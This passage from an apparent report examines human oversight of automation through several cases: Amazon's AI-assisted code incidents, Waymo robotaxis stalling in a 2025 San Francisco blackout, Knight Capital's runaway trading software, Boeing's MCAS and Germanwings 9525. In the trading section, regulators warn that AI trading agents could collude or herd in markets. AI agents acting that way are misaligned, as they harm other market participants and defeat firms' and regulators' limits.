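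A larger dispute followed in March over Amazon's shopping site. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) summarises reports of four serious incidents in one week, including a six-hour failure that locked shoppers out of checkout. The Financial Times saw two versions of a document for an internal meeting. The earlier version listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back months, but someone deleted that reference before the meeting. The Decoder, also citing the Financial Times, reported a new rule that junior and mid-level engineers must get a senior engineer's approval for all AI-assisted code changes.

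Amazon denies this. It says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, that none involved AI-written code, and that reports of new approval requirements for engineers who use AI are false. It also says that the Financial Times corrected some of its first report. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon said that junior and mid-level engineers don't need senior approval for AI-assisted changes.

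Amazon does seem to have tightened its checks. NDTV, citing documents obtained by Business Insider, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems that can directly affect customers. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible, wrote that temporary practices would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the shopping site. Both accounts could be partly right if the extra checks apply to every change on those systems, whether or not an engineer used AI. The rule requiring senior approval specifically for AI-assisted changes remains unconfirmed, so it would be wrong to cite it as Amazon's policy.

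Such a rule might not have prevented the one incident that Amazon links to AI. Amazon says an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. It classes this as a user error and says its systems let the error spread further than they should have. The engineer held the decision right, but the tool's advice partly determined what the engineer did. A senior reviewer who relied on the same wiki might have approved the action too. Correcting the wiki and limiting how far one mistake can spread would help even when the reviewer is wrong.

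*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026) recommends settling who may make each kind of decision about experiments that AI runs, such as proposing, approving, redirecting or stopping one. Job titles don't settle this, since an agent with the role of "critic" may find a flaw in an experiment but have no power to halt it. In AutoResearchClaw, one of the systems the paper examines, AI agents can move through the stages of a project by themselves, but at set checkpoints a researcher controls whether the work continues.

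Zheng and colleagues warn that a checkpoint of this kind can become "ceremonial". To make a real decision, the researcher must be able to inspect the evidence and the objections to it, ask for further tests, and refuse approval. Like the refund clerk with 400 proposals a shift, a researcher with too many experiments to approve doesn't have time to do this.

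## Waymo's robotaxis in the San Francisco power cut

Remote staff at Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, became overloaded within hours, rather than over many months like code review at He and colleagues' company. On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across San Francisco, and Waymo's cars sent requests for human help faster than staff could respond.

The outage began at 1:09 pm with a fire at a substation owned by the power company PG&E, according to Smart Cities Dive (2025). Two hours later, the outage peaked at about 130,000 customers, nearly a third of those PG&E serves in the city. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, later testified that the cars handled the outage at first but overloaded the remote staff with requests by the evening, The Voice of San Francisco reports. Mission Local (2025) describes groups of up to five Waymos stalled at street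 corners in the rain. Waymo announced shortly after 7 pm that it had suspended service, and its cars returned on Sunday afternoon.

The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) lists 1,593 stops lasting two minutes or more. Waymo had about 1,000 cars in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), so some must have stopped more than once. Some reports misstated the number of stops as 1,500 stalled cars.

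The city's transportation authority, SFCTA (2026), reports that Waymos delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the one at the substation. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. Someone had to go out and move 62 or 63 of the cars. Waymo's roadside crews and tow trucks moved most of them, but police officers or other first responders had to move two.

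Accounts differ on what prompted the suspension, though both may be true. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* links it to the city's advice that residents stay off the streets. Mayor Daniel Lurie said that after hearing Waymo's cars were blocking emergency vehicles, he phoned its chief executive and asked for the cars to be removed immediately, and that the company complied. Lurie could only ask, because state agencies regulate robotaxis in California and the city has little authority over the cars.

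### Who decides at a dark junction

Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns crossing. Sometimes the car first sends a request to a remote assistant to confirm that its interpretation of the situation is correct.

Remote assistance is common in the industry. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) describes how staff at Aurora, a driverless truck company, advise its trucks much as a dispatcher advises a human driver. Waymo, answering the same questions from US Senator Edward Markey, says its assistants don't watch or steer the cars. When a car sends a request, an available assistant answers, usually within seconds, and then returns to a shared pool. The car can reject the answer, and its software usually resolves the question before anyone replies.

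This is a form of escalation in which the car's software decides when to ask a person for help. Waymo calls it "advice, not control", which is fair in that the car still steers itself. But when a car waits at a junction for an answer, this works like prior approval. If the assistant is too busy to reply, the car stays where it is, as it would if the assistant had refused.

Advice from a remote assistant can also decide what a car does. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites a federal investigation of a Waymo that illegally passed a school bus whose stop sign was extended. The car could have rejected the advice, but it relied on incorrect information from the assistant.

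About 70 assistants are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is one for every 43 cars, which may be plenty on an ordinary day if each request takes seconds. The assistants work in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, and if one centre has an outage, the others take over its requests. This backup helps much less when cars in a single city send more requests than all the centres together can handle.

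### How half an hour of extra requests causes an hour's wait

Waymo keeps the number of requests secret, so the following figures are invented. Suppose a company's remote staff can clear 40 requests a minute and normally receive 20. Then the traffic lights fail, and for 30 minutes the cars send 120 requests a minute.

The backlog grows by 120 − 40 = 80 requests a minute and reaches 2,400. If staff answer in order, the car that sent the last request waits 2,400 / 40 = 60 minutes. New requests then fall back to 20 a minute, but staff must answer these too, so the backlog shrinks by only 40 − 20 = 20 a minute and takes another 2,400 / 20 = 120 minutes to clear. A car that sends a routine request an hour after the surge ends still waits 30 minutes.

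This does not show up in average demand. The staff are busy only half the time on a normal day, and the surge adds 3,000 requests to a yearly total of about 10.5 million, or 0.03%. A manager who looked only at the averages might conclude that the company had too many assistants.

| Change to the example | Largest backlog | Longest wait | Time to clear it after the surge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,400 | 60 minutes | 120 minutes |
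| Twice as many staff | 1,200 | 15 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Cars send half as many requests during the surge | 600 | 15 minutes | 30 minutes |
| The company pauses service and ends the surge after 10 minutes | 800 | 20 minutes | 40 minutes |

Doubling the staff cuts the longest wait by three quarters, but avoiding a backlog would take enough people to handle six times normal demand. Few companies would pay for that every day to prepare for a rare emergency. Changing the software or pausing early is cheaper. The estimate in the last row is optimistic because cars already on the road would keep sending requests for help after the company stopped accepting passengers.

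In a real queue, delays can also create more requests, because a waiting car blocks the one behind it, which may then send its own. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggests that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could make delays spiral well beyond what a staff shortage would cause.

The order in which Waymo answers requests also matters. With 2,400 requests waiting, first come, first served could leave a car that is blocking an ambulance behind two thousand less urgent requests. When several Waymos are stopped in a line, advice to the third is useless until the first has moved. SFCTA reports that Waymo has since introduced a way to prioritise urgent problems.

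Waymo told the city that the surge of requests from its cars had also slowed its answers on the emergency hotline. Firefighters who needed a car moved therefore had trouble reaching the company at the same time as the car did.

### When every car stops

Stopping is a sensible fallback when one car can't handle a situation. The car turns on its hazard lights, other drivers go round it, and somebody sorts the problem out. This does more harm than the shop leaving a refund in a queue, because the car blocks part of the road, but the disruption to the city is manageable.

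A thousand cars following the same rule can block the streets that everyone needs, including the tow trucks. The 1,593 stops add up to at least 53 hours of stationary cars, counting each stop as only two minutes. Many probably lasted much longer, though some of the cars may have been stuck in ordinary gridlock. When Waymos travel in a line and the first one doesn't know what to do, "the rest turn into paperweights", says Sam Gebler, president of the local firefighters' union, in KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026).

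"Minimal risk condition" is the engineering term for the state a car should reach when it can't continue its trip. Smith wants the industry's definition to include a minimum standard, so that stopping in a lane of moving traffic would not automatically qualify. He says a car that does this when a human driver wouldn't is arguably at level 3 of driving automation, which requires a person ready to take over, rather than level 4, which doesn't.

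A better fallback is to pull over and park. Waymo eventually told its fleet to do this and brought the cars back to its depots in waves. But a car needs a free space and a clear path to it, and both become scarce as traffic backs up, so the instruction would have worked better at three in the afternoon than in the evening.

The power cut also disrupted mobile networks, and experts told Axios they suspected the cars had lost contact with the remote staff. Waymo later mentioned only the backlog in its explanation. The company says a car that loses its connection can keep driving until it finds a place to pull over. If lost connections had been the main cause, more of the cars should have ended up at the kerb. Waymo could also still send instructions to its fleet in the evening. The backlog is therefore the better-supported explanation, though a weak signal could have slowed individual answers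 and lengthened the queue.

The mobile network is a possible common-cause failure, whether or not it contributed to the problems that day. A power cut can increase the need for remote help and also cut the connection that carries it, in which case hiring more assistants wouldn't help the disconnected cars.

### An operational failure

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving car safety, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the stoppage an "operational management failure" because Waymo couldn't help so many cars at once. He also thought the company should have suspended service as soon as the cars started having trouble.

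Waymo emphasises the size of the power cut more than Koopman does, but its explanation supports much of his diagnosis. The company introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when it had few cars, and they worked in smaller outages. It is now changing them "to match our current scale", which implies that it had let the fleet outgrow them. A power cut was also foreseeable. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Axios that "California loses power all the time".

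Koopman's claim that Waymo stopped too late is harder to check. The company announced the suspension six hours after the outage began, but if the cars' problems began only in the evening, the delay after that may have been much shorter. A timeline would settle this, but according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), Waymo cited trade secrets and declined to publicly give regulators a timeline or the number of stalled cars.

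Waymo's main remedy is to have its cars request remote help less often. It can now tell the whole fleet about a regional power cut. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) quotes Jain telling the city's supervisors that cars at dark traffic lights then "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". This addresses the source of the surge in requests without extra staff. It also returns to the car a decision that Waymo once wanted a person to confirm.

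That is probably a good trade. Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, and a human check that arrives after an hour has little value. But there was one long stop for every four or five crossings, and some cars may have crossed only after a long wait, so the 7,000 figure can't be read as a success rate. The change also creates a new shared dependency, because a mistaken message about a power cut would affect every car that received it.

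The remedy is also specific to dark traffic lights. In a flood or an earthquake, the number of assistants and the decision to pause would matter again. Waymo has disclosed less about these two factors. Sam Cooper, who manages its incident response, told the supervisors that the company had improved staffing for major incidents, but couldn't say how many people it had added.

Waymo's competitor Zoox takes a more general approach. In its own reply to Markey, Zoox writes that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and will reduce the number of available robotaxis if necessary. This limits the fleet to the number of cars the staff can help, whatever the reason for the requests. But Zoox had only a limited, invitation-only service in San Francisco in December 2025, so the approach has not yet been tested with a large fleet in a citywide emergency.

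### What regulators can now do

Much of the political criticism concerned where the assistants work. Markey's office found that Waymo was the only one of seven companies to use remote assistants overseas, and a San Francisco supervisor asked how the company could justify relying on people in the Philippines during a local emergency. The distance had little to do with the delays in December. A message typically takes 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and Waymo's American centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad, whereas cars were waiting many minutes for an assistant to become free. The more useful finding in Markey's report is that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars need help.

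California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which decides whether driverless cars may use public roads, adopted new rules in April 2026. Companies must now answer emergency responders within 30 seconds (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Local emergency officials can also order driverless cars out of an area, and the company must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes. If this rule had existed in December, San Francisco could have ordered the cars away from the fires without the mayor phoning the chief executive, although the order would not have freed a car boxed in by other traffic.

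The DMV had planned to require a permit for remote assistants but dropped the idea, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Assistants must still have training and a driving licence, though a foreign licence is enough. Neither the DMV's announcement nor the Assembly's paper mentions a minimum number of assistants or a limit on how long a car may wait for one. Koopman and Cummings had asked for something closer to such limits. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, they propose extra permit requirements for fleets above a certain size, so that owners have to prove they can handle a large-scale failure.

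Companies must now also report "immobilizations", and say whether several of their cars were immobilised at once. But the definition covers only cars that can't continue and that somebody has to retrieve or drive away. On 20 December, it would have included the 62 or 63 cars that people moved, but excluded nearly all of the 1,593 long stops.

A second state agency, the California Public Utilities Commission, licenses the passenger service. In May 2026 it asked Waymo how the company protects riders during major disruptions, and in August it approved Waymo's expansion to more of the state. San Diego's transit agency had objected, citing the power cut as evidence that Waymos could block its buses and trolleys. In *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, Huneycutt (2026) replied for the commission that safe operation on the roads was a matter for the DMV. But the DMV had approved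 the larger area on 21 November 2025, a month before the power cut, so neither agency considered San Diego's concern when approving the expansion.

The DMV has since removed part of a company's authority. It used to have few options short of suspending or revoking a permit, but the April rules let it restrict the size of a fleet, the roads it uses or the weather it drives in. In November 2026, it barred Waymo from the state's freeways after the company's cars repeatedly entered construction zones (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The cars could still carry passengers on other streets.

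### More stoppages in 2026

On 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis from the Chinese company Baidu stopped at once in Wuhan. Gioino (2026) reports that some passengers were stuck for up to two hours. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reports that the police blamed a "system failure" and said nobody was hurt. Passengers also had trouble getting help. City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* describes a man stuck in the middle of a ring road with trucks speeding past on both sides. He repeatedly used the car's screen to call for help, and each time the system hung up.

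Waymo's cars got stuck in San Francisco again on the evening of 4 July. More than 30 were stuck in the only parking area for the city's fireworks show, KQED reports, and others blocked the streets and trapped shuttle buses as the crowd left. Some had run out of charge, according to *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026). Remote assistants can't recharge a car, so having more of them would not have got those cars moving. Lurie wrote to the state that "regulating for typical conditions is no longer enough" and asked that companies prove their fleets can handle major events before deploying them.

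When a storm reached the Bay Area on 18 November, Waymo acted sooner. It had followed the forecast and reduced its fleet beforehand, and it paused service at about 11 am, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck on flooded* that several cars still got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams. Having fewer cars out probably limited the disruption, but an earthquake would give the company no time to reduce its fleet.

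## Knight Capital's trading failure and automatic limits in markets

On the morning of 1 August 2012, trading software at Knight Capital, a US stockbroking firm, bought and sold hundreds of millions of shares by mistake. The firm lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes, whereas Waymo's remote staff had several hours to see their problem grow. Knight's software was conventional automation that followed fixed instructions, not AI. Staff had the power to disconnect it at any moment, but they didn't know what was wrong and had no agreed rule for when to stop.

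### An old function on the eighth server

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, reconstructed the failure in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested them.

Knight handled about 10% of all trading in listed US shares. One of its systems, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to different trading venues. The New York Stock Exchange was about to launch a programme for small investors' orders, and Knight wrote code to take part. This code was meant to replace Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, that had once switched Power Peg on. A "yes" would therefore still switch on Power Peg on any server that lacked the new code.

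Power Peg used to count the shares it had traded and stop when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to another part of the program and didn't test Power Peg again. After that, Power Peg would keep sending orders indefinitely if anything switched it back on.

Knight began installing the new code on 27 July, a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody noticed. Knight didn't require a second person to check the work.

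### What the staff knew, and when

At 8:01 am on 1 August, one of Knight's systems began sending automatic emails that named SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". By the time the market opened at 9:30, it had sent 97 of them to a group of employees. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, its staff generally didn't read them, and nobody had the job of acting on them. Even someone who opened one might not have recognised the name of a function Knight had stopped using nine years earlier.

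When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly and the eighth started sending orders without stopping. Senior staff noticed at the opening that a large volume of shares was building up in an internal account, the 33 Account. They could see that something was wrong but couldn't quickly tell where the shares had come from, because the account held shares from several sources. Their main monitoring screen raised no alarms and didn't display the account's $2 million limit, so staff had to remember it. The screen also fell behind when trading was heavy, which made its figures wrong.

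Knight had no procedure for an incident like this and no guidance for its technicians on when to disconnect a faulty system. They looked for the cause while SMARS went on trading. At some point (the SEC gives no time), they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. Undoing the latest change is often a sensible first move, but those seven servers had been working correctly, and new orders then set off Power Peg on them too.

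Unlike a repair, disconnecting SMARS from the market would have stopped the faulty orders even if the technicians had misdiagnosed the cause. But it would also have turned away customers on a busy morning, and without a written rule, whoever did it would have had to defend the decision alone. That may be why the technicians tried to repair the system first, although the SEC doesn't explain their reasoning.

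By the end, 212 customer orders had produced more than 4 million trades, an average of about 1,500 a second. Knight held about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of others that it would have to buy back. In 37 stocks, Knight made more than half of all trades and the price moved by over 10%, so other investors also paid or received the wrong price. Knight's shares lost three-quarters of their value in two days, according to the Associated Press' *Knight Capital will pay $12M for trading glitch* (2013). A rival, Getco, helped rescue the firm and later merged with it.

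### Checking orders before they leave

Nobody can approve 1,500 trades a second, and supervision is of little use if a person needs several minutes to understand what is happening. The alternative is a hard limit that works as fast as the trading software. In the US, the SEC's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5*, adopted in November 2010, required brokers to have such a limit from July 2011, more than a year before Knight's failure.

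Under the rule, a broker's systems must reject any order that would take the firm, or one of its customers, over a total set in advance. They must also reject orders whose price or size looks wrong, or which appear to be duplicates. The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) states that these checks must be automatic and happen before an order reaches the exchange, so a broker may not let a bad order through and then try to cancel it quickly.

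Knight had set a $2 million limit on the 33 Account but hadn't connected it to anything that could block an order. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, to a total of about $6.65 billion. At that rate, a working limit would have stopped the orders in about a second. Even a $100 million limit would have stopped them in about 40 seconds, and if losses rose in proportion to the positions, Knight would have lost about $7 million.

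A simpler check could have compared the orders entering SMARS with those leaving it. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but it didn't pass this on to SMARS.

Knight knew how to build such limits, since one of its trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically when they lost too much. The firm also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend drill and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but didn't ask whether others could also send mistaken orders.

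The rule also requires the chief executive to certify every year that the firm's controls comply. In March 2012, Knight's chief executive certified only that the firm had "processes" to comply, which the SEC accepts was an unintentional drafting error. Compliance staff had reviewed the existing controls but hadn't considered what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. Knight later paid $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

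### Switches and pauses

Pre-trade checks catch only the errors their designers thought of. Firms and exchanges can add two broader limits. A kill switch cuts off all orders from one firm or system. A trading pause, often called a circuit breaker, stops all trading in one product or across the whole market. The New York Stock Exchange introduced circuit breakers in 1988, after the October 1987 crash.

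| Limit | What it stops | What triggers it | How trading restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade check | Orders that break a set limit | The broker's software | The broker may raise the limit but must record why |
| Kill switch | All orders from one firm or system | A person, or a program that watches for trouble | The firm decides |
| Trading pause | Everyone's orders for a product or a whole market | The exchange's software | Usually by itself, after a set time |

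A manual kill switch might not have saved Knight, because its staff would still have had to decide to use it. A rule written in advance makes that decision easier. For example, a firm could require staff to disconnect a system if an account is over its limit and nobody can explain why within 60 seconds. At Knight's average rate, the unwanted positions would by then have reached about $150 million, or about 2% of the final total.

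### Five seconds in May 2010

The best-known evidence for pauses comes from the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. It began in the market for the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) studied it in *The Flash Crash*, using records that identified the account behind every trade in that market.

At 2:32 pm, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. Its sales target each minute was 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, so it sold faster when other people traded more. If volume rose from 10,000 contracts a minute to 80,000, its target for the next minute would rise from 900 to 7,200.

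The price fell 5.1% in 13 minutes. By 2:45:28, the waiting buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. Software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, which runs the market, then paused trading for five seconds to prevent a cascade of further falls. Prices stabilised when trading resumed, and the contract rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes.

The timing is good evidence that the pause helped. The fund's program had sold only about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts by then, so the recovery can't be explained by the program having finished selling. But this was a single event, and such low prices might have attracted buyers within seconds anyway. Kirilenko and colleagues, who recommend using short pauses more often, offer a reason to expect them to work. When trading is fast, everyone tries to act first, and a pause followed by an orderly reopening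 lets buyers and sellers return together.

The pause protected only the E-mini. Many individual shares and funds kept falling, and between 2:40 and 3:00 pm investors made more than 20,000 trades at least 60% away from the 2:40 prices. Some sold at these prices because they had left standing orders to sell if the price dropped. Regulators and exchanges have since added circuit breakers for single shares. A committee advising US regulators after the crash said the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short if major news broke, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

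Pre-trade checks might not have helped in this case. Rule 15c3-5 doesn't cover futures contracts, and the fund intended to sell. Its order was badly designed for a nervous market, but it wasn't the kind of mistake such checks are meant to catch.

### False stops, and who may lift them

Automatic limits also stop sound trading. Suppose a firm trades for 390 minutes a day on 252 days a year, which is about 98,000 minutes, and its limit wrongly stops trading in one minute out of 10,000. The firm will have about ten false stops a year. If its software runs out of control once every five years, staff will see about 49 false stops for every real one, and they may get used to lifting the stop without investigating. Raising the limit would make false stops rarer, but the firm would lose more money before a real stop.

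Stopping trading can also do damage. If a firm buys shares and plans to protect itself by selling futures against them, a kill switch that acts between the two trades leaves it with the shares and no protection. If many firms' limits stop their trading in the same falling market, fewer buyers remain and prices may fall further.

Someone must therefore have the right to lift a limit. According to the SEC's staff, a broker may raise a limit that has blocked orders if the circumstances justify it, but it must follow its own supervisory procedures and record its reasons. A customer who trades through the broker can't raise its own limit during the day, which keeps the decision away from the party that most wants to continue trading. *Market Access Rule*, by the brokerage industry's self-regulator, FINRA, also mentions periodic tests of the controls as the basis for the chief executive's yearly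 certificate.

The staff's answers don't specify which of the broker's employees should decide. It makes sense to let many people stop a system but only a few restart it. An unnecessary stop loses some business, but restarting Knight's software with the fault still in it would have kept losing about $10 million a minute. Whoever restarts the system should be able to explain what went wrong, and ideally shouldn't be the trader whose profits depend on the decision.

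The five-second pause in 2010 ended automatically, so nobody could lift it too early or too late. But five seconds was too short for anyone to find the cause, and trading would have resumed even if the cause had been a fault like Knight's.

### AI agents that trade

Rule 15c3-5 covers every order a broker sends to a stock exchange, so an AI agent's orders should go through the same checks as a person's. The limit on the total would also catch an agent that split a large trade into small orders.

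Central banks are more worried about many agents acting alike. In November 2026, US Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr warned about traders using a few AI models trained on overlapping data, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). European Central Bank president Christine Lagarde had raised a similar concern that autumn, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026).

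A firm's own limits don't address the risk that many firms' agents will sell at once. Suppose 50 funds each allow their agent to sell up to $25 million of shares at a time, and the same news leads every agent to sell $20 million within a minute. The market has to absorb $1 billion of sales, even though no agent has broken its limit and no firm's software is faulty.

AI agents disrupting markets is mostly a concern for the future. Breeden of the Bank of England said in a June 2026 speech, *Agents of change*, that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. She gave no example of AI agents disrupting a market. Lagarde said that most current uses involved limited autonomy, though agents were beginning to gain more discretion over trading strategies.

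The Bank of England's warnings have become more specific. In October 2025, Jonathan Hall, an external member of its Financial Policy Committee, told members of parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at the time but was watching for herding, in which traders copy one another, according to the journalist Les Commons in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. Three months later, a parliamentary committee accused the Bank and the UK's financial conduct regulator of a "wait-and-see approach" that exposed the public to potential harm, Computer Weekly reports. By November 2026, Hall was warning that trading agents could collude, make prices more volatile and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers, according to Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*. This warning about what agents could do is compatible with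 his earlier statement, which was about current risks. The Financial Policy Committee also examined how agents at different institutions might interact or respond to similar information, Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports.

Breeden thinks it is unrealistic to have a person in the loop for everything agents do. She asks whether markets need new circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a crash. She also asks whether agents' objectives could include public policy goals, but an objective, like an instruction, is not a hard limit. The Bank is running simulations with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements to find out which design features lead agents to herd.

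A market-wide pause may also work less well with AI agents than it did in 2010. Prices recovered then because some traders were willing to buy when others were selling. If most traders relied on the same few models, their agents might reach the same conclusion and keep selling after a five-second pause. AI models tend to share errors, but firms give their agents different data, goals and risk limits, which could be enough to make some of them buy.

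## Pilots, automatic flight controls and the two-person cockpit

An exchange can pause trading while people work out what has gone wrong, but an aircraft has to keep flying. If a pilot or an automatic system fails in the air, someone or something on board must take over immediately. Two cases, neither involving AI, show what can happen when too much control rests with a piece of software, as in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, or with one man, as on Germanwings flight 9525.

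### MCAS and its single sensor

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing mounted them further forward. In some steep, slow manoeuvres this made the nose rise too easily. Boeing wanted pilots of older 737s to switch to the MAX with little retraining, so it added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal part of the tail.

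MCAS acted when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, became too large. The aircraft had two sensors for measuring it, but MCAS used only one on each flight. If that sensor gave a false high reading, MCAS pushed the nose down when it didn't need to. Each push could move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees, about half of the travel available in that direction. The pilots could reverse the movement with a switch on the control column, but MCAS could act again five seconds after they released it. Boeing had limited the size of each push but not the total movement from repeated pushes.

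Boeing also left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. The pilots had formal authority over the aircraft and could cut power to the motor that moved the tail, but they first had to recognise, within seconds, the effects of a system they had never heard of.

Lion Air flight 610 crashed 13 minutes after takeoff in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). Less than five months later, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing 157. On both flights, false readings from one sensor made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly.

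A different crew had flown the Lion Air aircraft the day before with the same fault. They cut power to the tail motor and landed safely, with the help of a third pilot travelling in the cockpit. The Ethiopian pilots also cut the power, as Boeing had advised after the first crash. But they were flying too fast to move the tail back by hand, and when they restored power, MCAS activated again.

After an 18-month investigation, a committee of the US House of Representatives criticised Boeing's assumptions about how quickly pilots would respond, Business Jet Traveler reports. Boeing had assumed they would take about four seconds, although one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator. Employees had raised concerns about MCAS, but Boeing dismissed the concerns or handled them poorly, according to AirInsight (2020). The committee also blamed "grossly insufficient oversight" by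 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report*, 2020). The majority party's staff wrote the report, so its judgements of blame are partly political. Its technical criticisms are better supported, because Boeing's redesign changed the features the report criticised.

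| | Original MCAS | Redesigned MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Used one | Compares two and stays off if they disagree |
| Repetition | Could keep acting on the same false reading | Acts once each time the angle becomes too large |
| Force | Repeated pushes could overpower the pilots | Pilots can always overcome it by pulling back on the column |

When two sensors disagree, their readings alone don't show which one is right, so the safe response is to switch MCAS off. A fault in either sensor now disables MCAS, which is acceptable because pilots can fly the aircraft without it. An aircraft that depended on the system would need a third sensor to identify the faulty one.

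The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020, after 20 months on the ground. Nearly 400 aircraft had the same flaw, and one redesign corrected it in all of them.

### Alone behind a locked door

On 24 March 2015, Germanwings flight 9525 was travelling from Barcelona to Düsseldorf with 144 passengers and six crew, according to *Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone*, a summary by BEA, France's accident investigators. When the captain left the cockpit for a short break, the co-pilot, Andreas Lubitz, locked him out and set the autopilot to descend into the French Alps, killing everyone on board.

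The cockpit door was part of the problem. Airlines had fitted reinforced doors after the hijackings of September 2001, and the crew could refuse entry even to someone who knew the emergency code. This protected the pilots from an attacker in the cabin but also let a lone pilot lock out the only other person who could fly the aircraft. The autopilot did not protect against this, because it carried out whatever descent the pilot selected.

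Medical checks had not stopped Lubitz from flying. FLYING's *Germanwings Final Report Released* reports that private doctors knew of his severe mental illness but didn't tell the aviation authorities, partly because confidentiality rules were unclear. Lubitz hid his illness because he feared losing his licence. The investigators made 11 recommendations, mainly on assessing and supporting pilots' mental health. Such measures address the cause of the problem, but they work only if ill pilots are willing to admit it.

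### A rule dropped and then restored

Three days after the crash, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) recommended that airlines keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times. EASA's *SIB 2015-04* (2015) also allowed other measures that addressed the same risks. A flight attendant usually came in when a pilot went to the toilet. A flight attendant can't fly the aircraft, but can open the door and call for help.

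The following year EASA asked the industry whether the measure was working. It received 3,784 responses, 86% of them from individual pilots, according to EASA's *Summary of survey results* (2016). To keep pilots from dominating the results, EASA also analysed a balanced group of 268 responses. Of these, 165 rejected the measure as ineffective or inappropriate and 81 supported it. The most common objection was that the procedure could weaken security. Respondents also mentioned distraction in the cockpit and extra work for cabin crew.

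Pilots' unions were among the critics. In *Minimum Occupancy of the Flight Deck* (2016), the European Cockpit Association argued that the recommendation didn't rest on a thorough risk assessment and that the crash was an extremely rare event. In July 2016 EASA relaxed its advice and let each airline decide after assessing its own risks. Claros (2016), in *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy*, described the new guidance as "kind of loose". The Flight Safety Foundation reported that Australia's regulator made a similar change.

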